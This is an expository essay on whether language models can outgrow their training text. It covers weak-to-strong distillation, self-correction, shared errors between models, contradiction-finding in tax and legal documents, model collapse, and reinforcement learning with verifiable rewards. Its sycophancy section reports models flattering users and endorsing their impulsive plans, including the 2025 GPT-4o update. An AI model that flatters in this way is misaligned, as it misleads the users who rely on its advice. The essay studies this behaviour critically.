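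### Separating the teacher from the reward

Recent experiments on language models often combine a weak teacher with a reward, which makes it easy to credit the teacher with gains that came from the reward. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports enough comparisons to separate their effects. The reward came from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The teachers had 4 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. The scores are average percentages on four mathematics tests and four kinds of logic and number puzzle.

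| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 4B teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| 8B student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| Student trained on the reward only | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| Student trained to match the teacher only | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Student trained on both by reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 |

In mathematics, the reward alone added 13.4 points, the teacher alone 13.5, and the two together 25.9. Training the student to match the teacher improved it quickly but left it near the teacher's level. Reverse distillation instead compares the teacher before and after its own reward training to find the direction in which that training moved it. The method then enlarges whatever part of the reward's change to the student lies along this direction, by half in the default setting, so the teacher adds nothing where the reward produces no change. If the reward alone would move the student by (2,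 1) and the teacher's direction is (1, 0), the student moves by (3, 1). If the reward alone would move it by (−2, 1), against the teacher's direction, it moves by (−3, 1).

So the reward determines what counts as better, and the teacher mostly affects how fast the student improves. One teacher solved only 29 percent of a set of logic puzzles, but its student quickly reached about 88 percent. The table's scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, which favors fast learners, so they exaggerate the teacher's effect on the final level. The teacher had also already learned from the same kind of reward, so even the "teacher only" row indirectly reflects a checker's verdicts.

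Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, ran a cleaner test, with no reward in the student's training at all. They took two weaker models, of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and used the difference between them as a guide to what improves with size. A model gives each possible next word a score before converting the scores to probabilities. The student's target was

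student's original scores + α × (scores of the 4B model − scores of the 0.6B model).

If the student rates two continuations of a proof equally, but the 4B model rates the valid one 2 points higher and the 0.6B model rates it only 0.5 points higher, the target at α = 1 favors the valid one by 1.5 points, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. After training on such targets, an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 17.0 to 23.0 percent on competition mathematics, though the two models used to build the targets scored 14.9 and 1.7 percent. On programming, the student gained only 1.2 percentage points.

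Here the model improved on both its weaker supervisors and its own earlier performance. The gain is modest compared with gains from methods that use a reward, and it may partly reflect ability the student already had, since the developers of this model family had trained the 8-billion-parameter version on the outputs of a much larger one.

### Errors that a student learns

Burns and colleagues also simulated supervisors with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. The student did much better than its labels when the mistakes were random, but improved very little when the task was set up so that it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. When the supervisor was wrong about the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to spot, students picked up the mistakes much faster than a small model's natural ones.

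Equally accurate labels can affect a model differently, as the city's grants show. Two clerks each mark 1,000 applications and get 900 right. The first clerk's 100 mistakes are random slips. The second follows the 2019 note and turns down all 100 tenants who qualify under the ordinance. A model trained on the first clerk's labels could end up close to 100 percent accurate, because nothing about an application predicts a slip. A model trained on the second clerk's labels can reduce its penalty by learning to reject tenants, and more labels from the same clerk only make the pattern clearer. Models learn consistent falsehoods from pretraining text for much the same reason.

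In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in a sentence along the lines of "I think this is correct", and asked what the model thought. The model could then match the supervisor by simply copying that opinion. The average gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and the remedy that had recovered around 80 percent now recovered under 5 percent.

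Burns and colleagues think human supervisors could be worse in this respect than the small models in their experiment. A language model has already learned in pretraining to predict people's mistakes, so it may imitate a rater's errors much more easily than those of a smaller model.

### What happens when people rate the answers

To train a chatbot on human ratings, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process can amplify systematic errors such as flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

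Suppose raters choose a wrong answer that agrees with the user over a correct but unwelcome one 60 percent of the time. A common type of reward model sets the difference between the two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot's training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If both answers were equally likely to begin with and β = 0.1, the agreeable answer ends up about 58 times as likely as the correct one, so the raters' mild preference becomes a nearly fixed one in the model. Low-temperature sampling also amplifies a majority's mistake, but here training builds the mistake into the model.

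*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right, and rated its answers as better. This second study is about personal conduct, where there is often no fact to get wrong, and it doesn't show which stage of training produced the flattery.

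An incident at OpenAI ties sycophancy more closely to ratings. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which praised users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The next month, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its explanation is a diagnosis and not the result of a controlled comparison. The incident does show that a test can miss sycophancy if it measures the same approval that caused it.

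Requests for policy advice often contain a cue to the answer the asker wants. If a councillor writes that the flood wall is a good idea and then asks for an assessment, the stated opinion indicates which answer would please, much like the sentence that Burns and colleagues added to their questions. Leaving the opinion out removes that cue, but not a preference that the raters share.

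## Finding flaws in a text and correcting them

A model that learned from flawed documents may still be able to find the flaws when asked to look for them. Editors often catch mistakes they could have made themselves. If models are also better at criticizing text than at writing it, they could improve their own drafts and correct the documents they learned from.

### Drafting, checking and discarding

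The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by comparing two accuracies. Acc_gen is the chance that a single answer from the model is correct. To measure Acc_ver, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker picks one. Acc_ver is the chance that the chosen answer is correct, and the gap is positive when

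Acc_ver > Acc_gen.

The checker can be the same model with different instructions, another model, a person or a test. It can also be a vote among the model's own answers, which produced a positive gap on three of the paper's test sets.

A checker can help only if the drafts differ in quality and its verdicts give some indication of which are better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a model that always gives its most probable answer can't improve this way, because the checker has nothing to choose between. Low-temperature sampling helps a model favor what most authors wrote over the mistakes of a careless few, but it makes checking less useful because the drafts are more alike.

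A system that uses a checker usually works in a cycle.

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. The checker accepts the draft or objects to it.
3. The system keeps an accepted draft. It discards a rejected one and asks for another, or returns it to the model for revision.
4. The new draft goes through the same check.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 answers and 300 of them are right. A checker that accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones passes 270 right answers and 140 wrong ones. About 66 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30 percent of the drafts, but the checker also rejects 30 right answers.

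Now suppose the checker makes the same mistake that produced the wrong drafts, and so accepts 90 percent of those too. It passes 270 right answers and 630 wrong ones, so 30 percent of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before the check. The check takes time and makes the answers look more trustworthy without improving them.

In general, if the checker accepts a share a of the right drafts and a share b of the wrong ones,

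odds of being right after the check = odds before × a/b.

The ratio a/b is 4.5 for the good checker and 1 for the one that shares the error. A second checker with the same rates as the good one but independent mistakes multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and raises the share of right answers to about 90 percent. The share doesn't change if the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first.

Revising answers carries a risk that discarding them doesn't, because a right answer flagged as wrong can be changed into a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 80 answers out of 100 right, and a review corrects a fifth of the wrong answers but also makes one in twenty of the right ones wrong. Four answers change in each direction, so the total stays at 80. The better the first drafts are, the lower the rate of false alarms must be for revision to improve them overall.

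### Models that review their own answers

The simplest method is to ask a model to check its own work with no outside information. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes earlier results in which models generally failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction based on feedback from a prompted language model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

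One cause seems to be where the error appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models the same errors twice, once in a message from someone else and once in the model's own unfinished output. Models corrected many errors in other people's text that they left alone in their own. Tsui calls this the blind spot, and its rate is roughly the share of errors that a model could correct as a reader but not as the writer. The rate averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5 and 41.4 percent.

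The models could correct these errors but weren't doing so. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent. Tsui suggests that models rarely produce the words that begin a correction if they have seen few examples of people correcting themselves. Several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing, most often began with such a word when responding to their own errors. The 64.5 percent figure may therefore be a poor guide to current models that reason before answering. It is still unclear why writing an error should make it harder to notice, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that earlier work on self-correction doesn't formally explain it.

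More self-criticism doesn't necessarily help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, past a certain point, small models were less accurate when their self-correction ran longer. This is only a correlation, and hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

Developers can take two precautions. *Cross-Context Review* moves the review to a new session, so that the model reads its draft as someone else's text. The paper predicts that this will avoid the blind spot but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a critic that may object only if it can name a specific mistake, and that must not write a new answer. A rule like this should reduce the number of right answers that a review makes wrong. Neither precaution gives the model new information, so a model that accepts the city's 1 in 100 flood figure will still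 accept it in a new session.

### Whether a second model catches the mistake

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on questions with three wrong options, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on a set where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

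Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, and company and architecture did not fully explain this. A second opinion from another company's best model is therefore less independent than it seems.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A well-written test contains tempting wrong answers, and people who fall for them also agree with one another, so the figures don't show that shared training text is the cause. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes make a model worse at checking another model's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated weaker models, and it underrated stronger ones because it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

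An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that no model answered correctly. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on each of six others, 36 models did.

Newer models show the same pattern in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

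A majority vote of the 15 models beat 11 of them and scored nearly ten points above their average of about 75 percent, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. But if the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Shared mistakes account for most of the difference.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

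### Tax cases with missing or conflicting facts

A policy adviser has to notice when a question can't be answered as it stands. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested models on this in *Solving Versus Verifying*, using 91 short cases about US federal income tax. For each case, a model received the statute, the facts and a question such as how much tax Alice owed in 2017. It had to give a dollar amount, or no answer if the facts didn't determine one.

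The researchers then introduced flaws into the cases in two ways. In 78 versions they removed a number that the calculation needed, so that "Alice was paid $39,212" became "Alice had income". In 108 versions they added a sentence that contradicted a stated fact. One version listed Alice and her husband as filing both jointly and separately. A careful adviser would decline to give a figure in either situation.

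In a separate request that required no calculation, the same model received the same material and only had to say whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, by choosing "none", "missing" or "contradiction". Sadowski and Chudziak combined the two requests into a simple safeguard that withholds the model's figure whenever the check returns "contradiction". All figures in the table are percentages averaged over three runs, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

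| Model | Correct on undamaged cases | Declined when a fact was missing | Declined when facts conflicted | Reported the conflict when asked to check | Declined on conflicts with the check added | Accuracy lost on undamaged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 77.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 92.3 | 4.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
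| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 7.4 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 0.0 |

In 63 to 76 percent of the contradictory cases, the four most accurate models gave the same answer as for the undamaged case, with no sign that anything was wrong. GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 whether or not the facts conflicted. When asked to check the conflicting facts, it pointed out that they described the couple as filing both jointly and separately. With the safeguard, the four models gave the answer for the undamaged case in only 11 to 15 percent of the contradictory cases.

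GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly on the undamaged cases, but these results shouldn't be used to rank the models. In the study's default settings they answered without reasoning first, and the single-number answer format left them little room for arithmetic. Sadowski and Chudziak use these two models only to show that the added check also works for models that behave differently.

The improvement seems to come from changing the task and not just from a second attempt. Withholding an answer whenever a model's three attempts at the calculation disagreed would have caught only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictions. This comparison is imperfect because four of the models ran at temperature zero, where repeated answers rarely differ.

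It is unknown why the models missed the contradictions while calculating. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, but a contradiction gives the model two values, and it can continue with either. They didn't examine the models' reasoning, so this is a guess.

The check was much less reliable for missing facts. The models reported missing facts in 80 percent of the undamaged cases, because a strict reader can nearly always ask for more, such as the taxpayer's age or itemized deductions. They wrongly reported a contradiction in 2.5 percent of those cases, so the safeguard acts only on reported contradictions.

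Even a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent matters when contradictions are rare. Across all six models, the check caught 77 percent of the contradictions. If one real tax file in 20 contained a contradiction, about 62 percent of the files the check flagged would contain one. If only one in 100 did, that share would fall to about 24 percent.

The contradictions in the study were also easier to spot than many real ones. The researchers wrote each conflicting sentence from a fixed table and inserted it without qualification into a short description. With the four most accurate models, the check caught at least 94 percent of the conflicts about filing status but only 30 to 59 percent of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents weren't strict contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who isn't legally a dependent.

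### Contradictions in real documents

Contradictions in real documents aren't planted, so there is no ready list to check a model's answers against. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. They gave each model a short prompt and, separately, a detailed one that defined a contradiction. The models flagged about 120 pairs of statements in all. Two of the researchers reviewed the pairs by hand and found 18 distinct real contradictions.

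The share of GPT-5.2's findings that were real was 9.1 percent with the short request and 26.3 percent with the definition. Gemini's share was 17.1 percent with the short request and 25.0 percent with the definition. One false alarm concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names its Irish company as the provider for European users and elsewhere directs privacy questions to its American company. These statements don't conflict. One real finding was in TikTok's policy, where the company denies sharing personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising but, in a long sentence elsewhere, allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising.

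Older programs built for this task found no real contradictions in the same policies, so the models were an improvement. The researchers counted borderline cases as false alarms, which makes the models look slightly worse. But nobody knows how many contradictions the models missed.

Of the 18 real contradictions, 15 were each found by only one combination of model and request. Requiring two combinations to agree on a finding would have discarded those 15. Voting can remove scattered mistakes from an answer, but a search for rare flaws may need to keep findings reported only once and check each one.

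Tax law provides a harder case, because the conflict lies in how several provisions interact. Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from tax, or up to $500,000 for some couples. People who have to sell early, for instance because of a new job, may get a reduced exclusion based on either limit, "whichever is applicable". The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky showed that the statute doesn't settle which limit applies when only one spouse has lived in the house long enough.

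Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, give the example of a husband who has long owned and lived in his house. His wife moves in when they marry, and a year later they sell because her workplace changes. One reading of the statute lets the couple exclude up to $500,000 of their gain from taxable income. Another lets them exclude up to $375,000, which is his full $250,000 plus half of hers. Tax regulations now prescribe the lower figure, but the statute's wording still allows both.

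The researchers tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could find this known inconsistency.

- Asked to find any inconsistencies in the section, GPT-4o missed it.
- Told that two rules both applied in some situation and gave different outcomes, it named the wrong pair.
- Directed to the phrase "whichever is applicable", it explained the conflict correctly.

Giving the model a version of the section in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, didn't change this score. The researchers ran each request only once in the main experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would succeed, and even weaker evidence about current models.

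They then used Prolog to do the reasoning. People or models write each reading of the statute as a set of rules, and a program searches for facts on which the readings give different amounts. The program doesn't skip clauses and gives the same result every time, but it can compare only the readings that someone has written down. GPT-4o's translation contained just one reading, so the program had nothing to compare. The translation also had other faults, such as reducing the exclusion for people who qualified for the full amount. GPT-5 identified these problems by comparing the translation with Lawsky's own code. The program reproduced the inconsistency only after the researchers corrected them.

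The experiment therefore shows that a formal translation can confirm a conflict an expert has already found and modeled. It is weaker evidence that the method would find a conflict nobody knew about, because GPT-5 had an expert's solution to work from.

A high detection rate can be misleading if the model also flags sound texts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a model to insert flaws into thousands of real contracts, then tested how well four small or older models could find them. In one collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a flaw in more than 90 percent of the altered contracts. But only about half of the contracts it flagged had been altered, and its overall accuracy was about 48 percent, roughly the same as chance. It was evidently reporting flaws in nearly every contract.

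Finding a conflict between two documents is harder than finding one within a single document. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) generated 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions in them. GPT-4o's F1 score for detecting them was 75.3 percent within a document and 46.9 percent across documents. Combining it with a smaller model built to compare sentences raised these scores to 89.5 and 70.9 percent. Human reviewers who rated the documents for quality noticed only 43 percent of the planted contradictions.

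The city's two grant rules are in different documents, so they belong to the harder group. A good contradiction finder could show the council that the rules conflict, but not which one to apply. The safeguard in the tax study also left contradictions unresolved, withholding the answer so that someone could ask Alice how she had filed.

### Contradictions and gaps

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing the two sentences that conflict, but a gap leaves no incorrect sentence to find. In the tax cases, a missing income was obvious because the calculation needed it. But a council can leave the pumps out of the cost of a flood wall and still get a total that looks complete.

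A reader told to look for anything missing will usually find something, as the models did when they reported missing facts in most of the undamaged tax cases. A list of required contents reduces this problem. Aryal and colleagues also had models check the ten privacy policies for the disclosures that Article 13 of the EU's data protection law requires. The best F1 score was 94 percent, compared with 48 percent for an older specialized program. GPT-5.2 achieved it with the short request, which didn't include the legal requirements, so these presumably came from its training data.

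The same models that produced mostly false alarms when searching for contradictions were therefore good at finding which items on a known list were missing from a policy. The list makes a gap close to a contradiction, because the law requires an item that the policy lacks. For the city, a standard that required every flood plan to describe how rainwater drains from behind the wall would make the missing pumps easy to find, but someone must already have learned that plans need this and written it down.

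Models don't always know what the law requires. In Roy Choudhury and colleagues' test, noticing that a contract lacked something the law required was one of the hardest tasks for two of the models. When the models had to name the law that a flawed clause broke, fewer than 14 percent of their citations matched. Manrique and colleagues' newer models did better at citing Colombian law, but only about half of the provisions they cited were correct. A reviewer should therefore look up any law that a model cites as the reason for an objection.

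Some governments have begun to use AI to review their own rules. In San Francisco, City Attorney David Chiu worked with Stanford University's RegLab, which applies AI to law and government. RegLab's tool found hundreds of provisions in the city's very long municipal code that required officials to write reports. City staff reviewed the list, and in 2025 Chiu proposed to abolish, merge or change roughly a third of the requirements, including one about sidewalk newspaper racks that the city no longer had.

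This was a search for one kind of provision, which is easier than a search for contradictions. A lawyer can confirm each result by reading the section. The flaw in the newspaper-rack rule also couldn't be found by reading the code, because the code was consistent on the subject. Staff could see that the rule was useless because they knew what was on the sidewalks.

In July 2025, Virginia's then-governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations and guidance to find redundant text and conflicts with statutes. If such a tool were about as precise as the models that read privacy policies, officials would have to examine between four and eleven findings for each real conflict. The tool could still be worthwhile, since people can't read every pair of provisions by hand, but lawyers would need to check its findings before the law was corrected.

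### When model output returns to the training text

Models now write many of the documents that later models will learn from. When developers repeatedly train models on unfiltered model output, quality and variety decline, which is called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose that one in 100 of the city's documents mentions the tenants in riverside basements. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the tenants is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If that happens, later models can't recover the subject from their data. Low-temperature sampling speeds up the loss because it favors whatever is already common.

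Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

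Later work showed that model collapse depends heavily on whether the original data is replaced. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on that output plus all the earlier data. Their mathematical analysis uses a simple model that fits a line to noisy data and then generates the next batch.

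- If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. After ten generations the error is ten times as large as after one.
- If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted line by a tenth as much. Squared errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. After ten generations the total is 1.55 times the first error, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

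Keeping the original documents prevents the collapse, at least in this setting and in the group's experiments with small models, but it also keeps the mistakes in those documents.

Developers have to select among a model's outputs to improve on the original data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that selecting generated examples can prevent the decline even when the checker is imperfect. In the earlier example, a model that is right 30 percent of the time, with the good checker, produces a training set that is 66 percent right. If the next model reproduces that proportion and the checker catches its mistakes equally well, the following set is about 90 percent right, and the one after that about 97 percent.

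But the checker may accept the same wrong answers every time. After the first round, those are the only mistakes left, so further rounds don't remove any and the share of right answers stays at 66 percent. Bingji Yi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). Training on verified output improves the model at first, but in the long run it moves the model towards the checker's own version of the truth, including any errors. A proof assistant or a physical test can be a good checker because its results don't depend on the documents under review. By contrast, an engineer who checked each new flood report against the old study would approve the 1 in 100 figure in every round.

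## Training on results instead of documents

Developers can also use a checker during training, rewarding the model for outputs that pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model no longer has to match anyone's text.

### How results replace imitation

A round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
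2. The checker gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In mathematics it may compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.
4. The model moves on to another problem with its parameters slightly changed.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so a success has three times as much influence as a failure. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

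Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best author, but their proof assumes that the model is trained to match the frequencies in the text. Training on results maximizes the expected score, E[r(x, y)], regardless of those frequencies, so the proof doesn't apply.

Suppose 2 percent of authors give the right answer to a question and the other 98 percent share a misconception. A vote would choose the misconception. Training on results can include a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, as in training on human ratings. Even with this penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 99.8 percent.

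The right answer must still turn up in some attempt before the checker can reward it, so pretraining on human text remains important.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human Go games. It then improved by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would make about once in 10,000 times, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it.

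In 2017, DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games and surpassed the top human players after three days of self-play. Its success answers an objection that *If Anyone Builds It* notes people could make about AlphaGo, that it was only applying human skills more consistently than humans do. AlphaZero, announced later that year, learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a similar way.

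When a Go program plays itself, one side wins, so even a weak program produces successes to learn from. Most problems don't guarantee this. A model trying to prove a hard theorem, for example, may fail every time. Its abilities before this training therefore matter much more, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives language models any abilities they didn't already have.

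### Whether training adds abilities or makes them reliable

A model that solves a problem only 2 percent of the time will usually solve it at least once in 100 attempts. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a p = 0.02 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k = 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If training raises p to 80 percent, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem occasionally before training.

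Training on results can improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and training raises its success rate on the first to 80 percent but lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 40 percent, but the average chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts falls from 87 to 50 percent.

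In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR training on mathematics, programming or questions about images. The trained models did better on single attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

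A model given many attempts at a problem may guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rarely solved problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original and trained models each had 25 that they solved at least once but in less than 5 percent of attempts. The original model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result, at least on that test.

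Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's output did enable it to produce solutions it could not produce before.

Even if they are right, RLVR can favor a rare answer because it is correct, whereas low-temperature sampling favors the most common one. A model that only learned to pick out the best ideas in its training text could still surpass everyone who wrote that text.

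Two replies from 2025 dispute the conclusion itself. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which models had already trained on heavily. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

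In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine these skills, on problems that required two operations in a row. The model got better at longer chains it had never practiced, whereas training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect. Someone who knows how to reverse a word and how to double its last letter may still need practice doing one after the other, and that practice can carry over to other pairs of operations.

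*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how a model can come to solve problems that were practically out of its reach without learning any new kind of step. If a solution needs 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, its chance of getting all 40 right is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. Even a hundred attempts would have only a 1.3 percent chance of including a success. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95 percent, the chance per attempt rises to about 13 percent, and a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a success.

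The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Its experiment took the problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them at each stage of training. Some became solvable, including problems from a test not used in training. But as training went on, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses canceled more and more of the gain.

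A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, a model fails all 256 about 77 percent of the time, so an unchanged model would also solve some of these problems if tested again. It is harder to explain by chance why, when the training updates came only from the hardest group of problems, the model's overall success within 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

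Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features, or recurring patterns of activity, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of a model's activity. Neither shows how many new problems a model can solve.

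RLVR can therefore help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but standard RLVR also removes some of the unusual solutions that a search might need. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three goals separately: preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent and discovering new ones. Rare solutions matter most on problems that nobody has solved, where a single success in many attempts is enough.

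### Erdős problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, if they really are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credited AI systems with significant contributions of their own, including work on an Erdős problem about distances between points.

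Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, then set up a more controlled test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collected 68 Erdős conjectures that were open as of August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model had no internet access but could use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

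Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and that four other models solved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It solved two of these five problems on every attempt (six out of six and four out of four) and two others on only one attempt in three. Most of the remaining problems went unsolved after two to five attempts each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

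The benchmark tests both finding a proof and writing it in Lean, so a low score may understate what a model can do. For the problem about distances, an OpenAI model's written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

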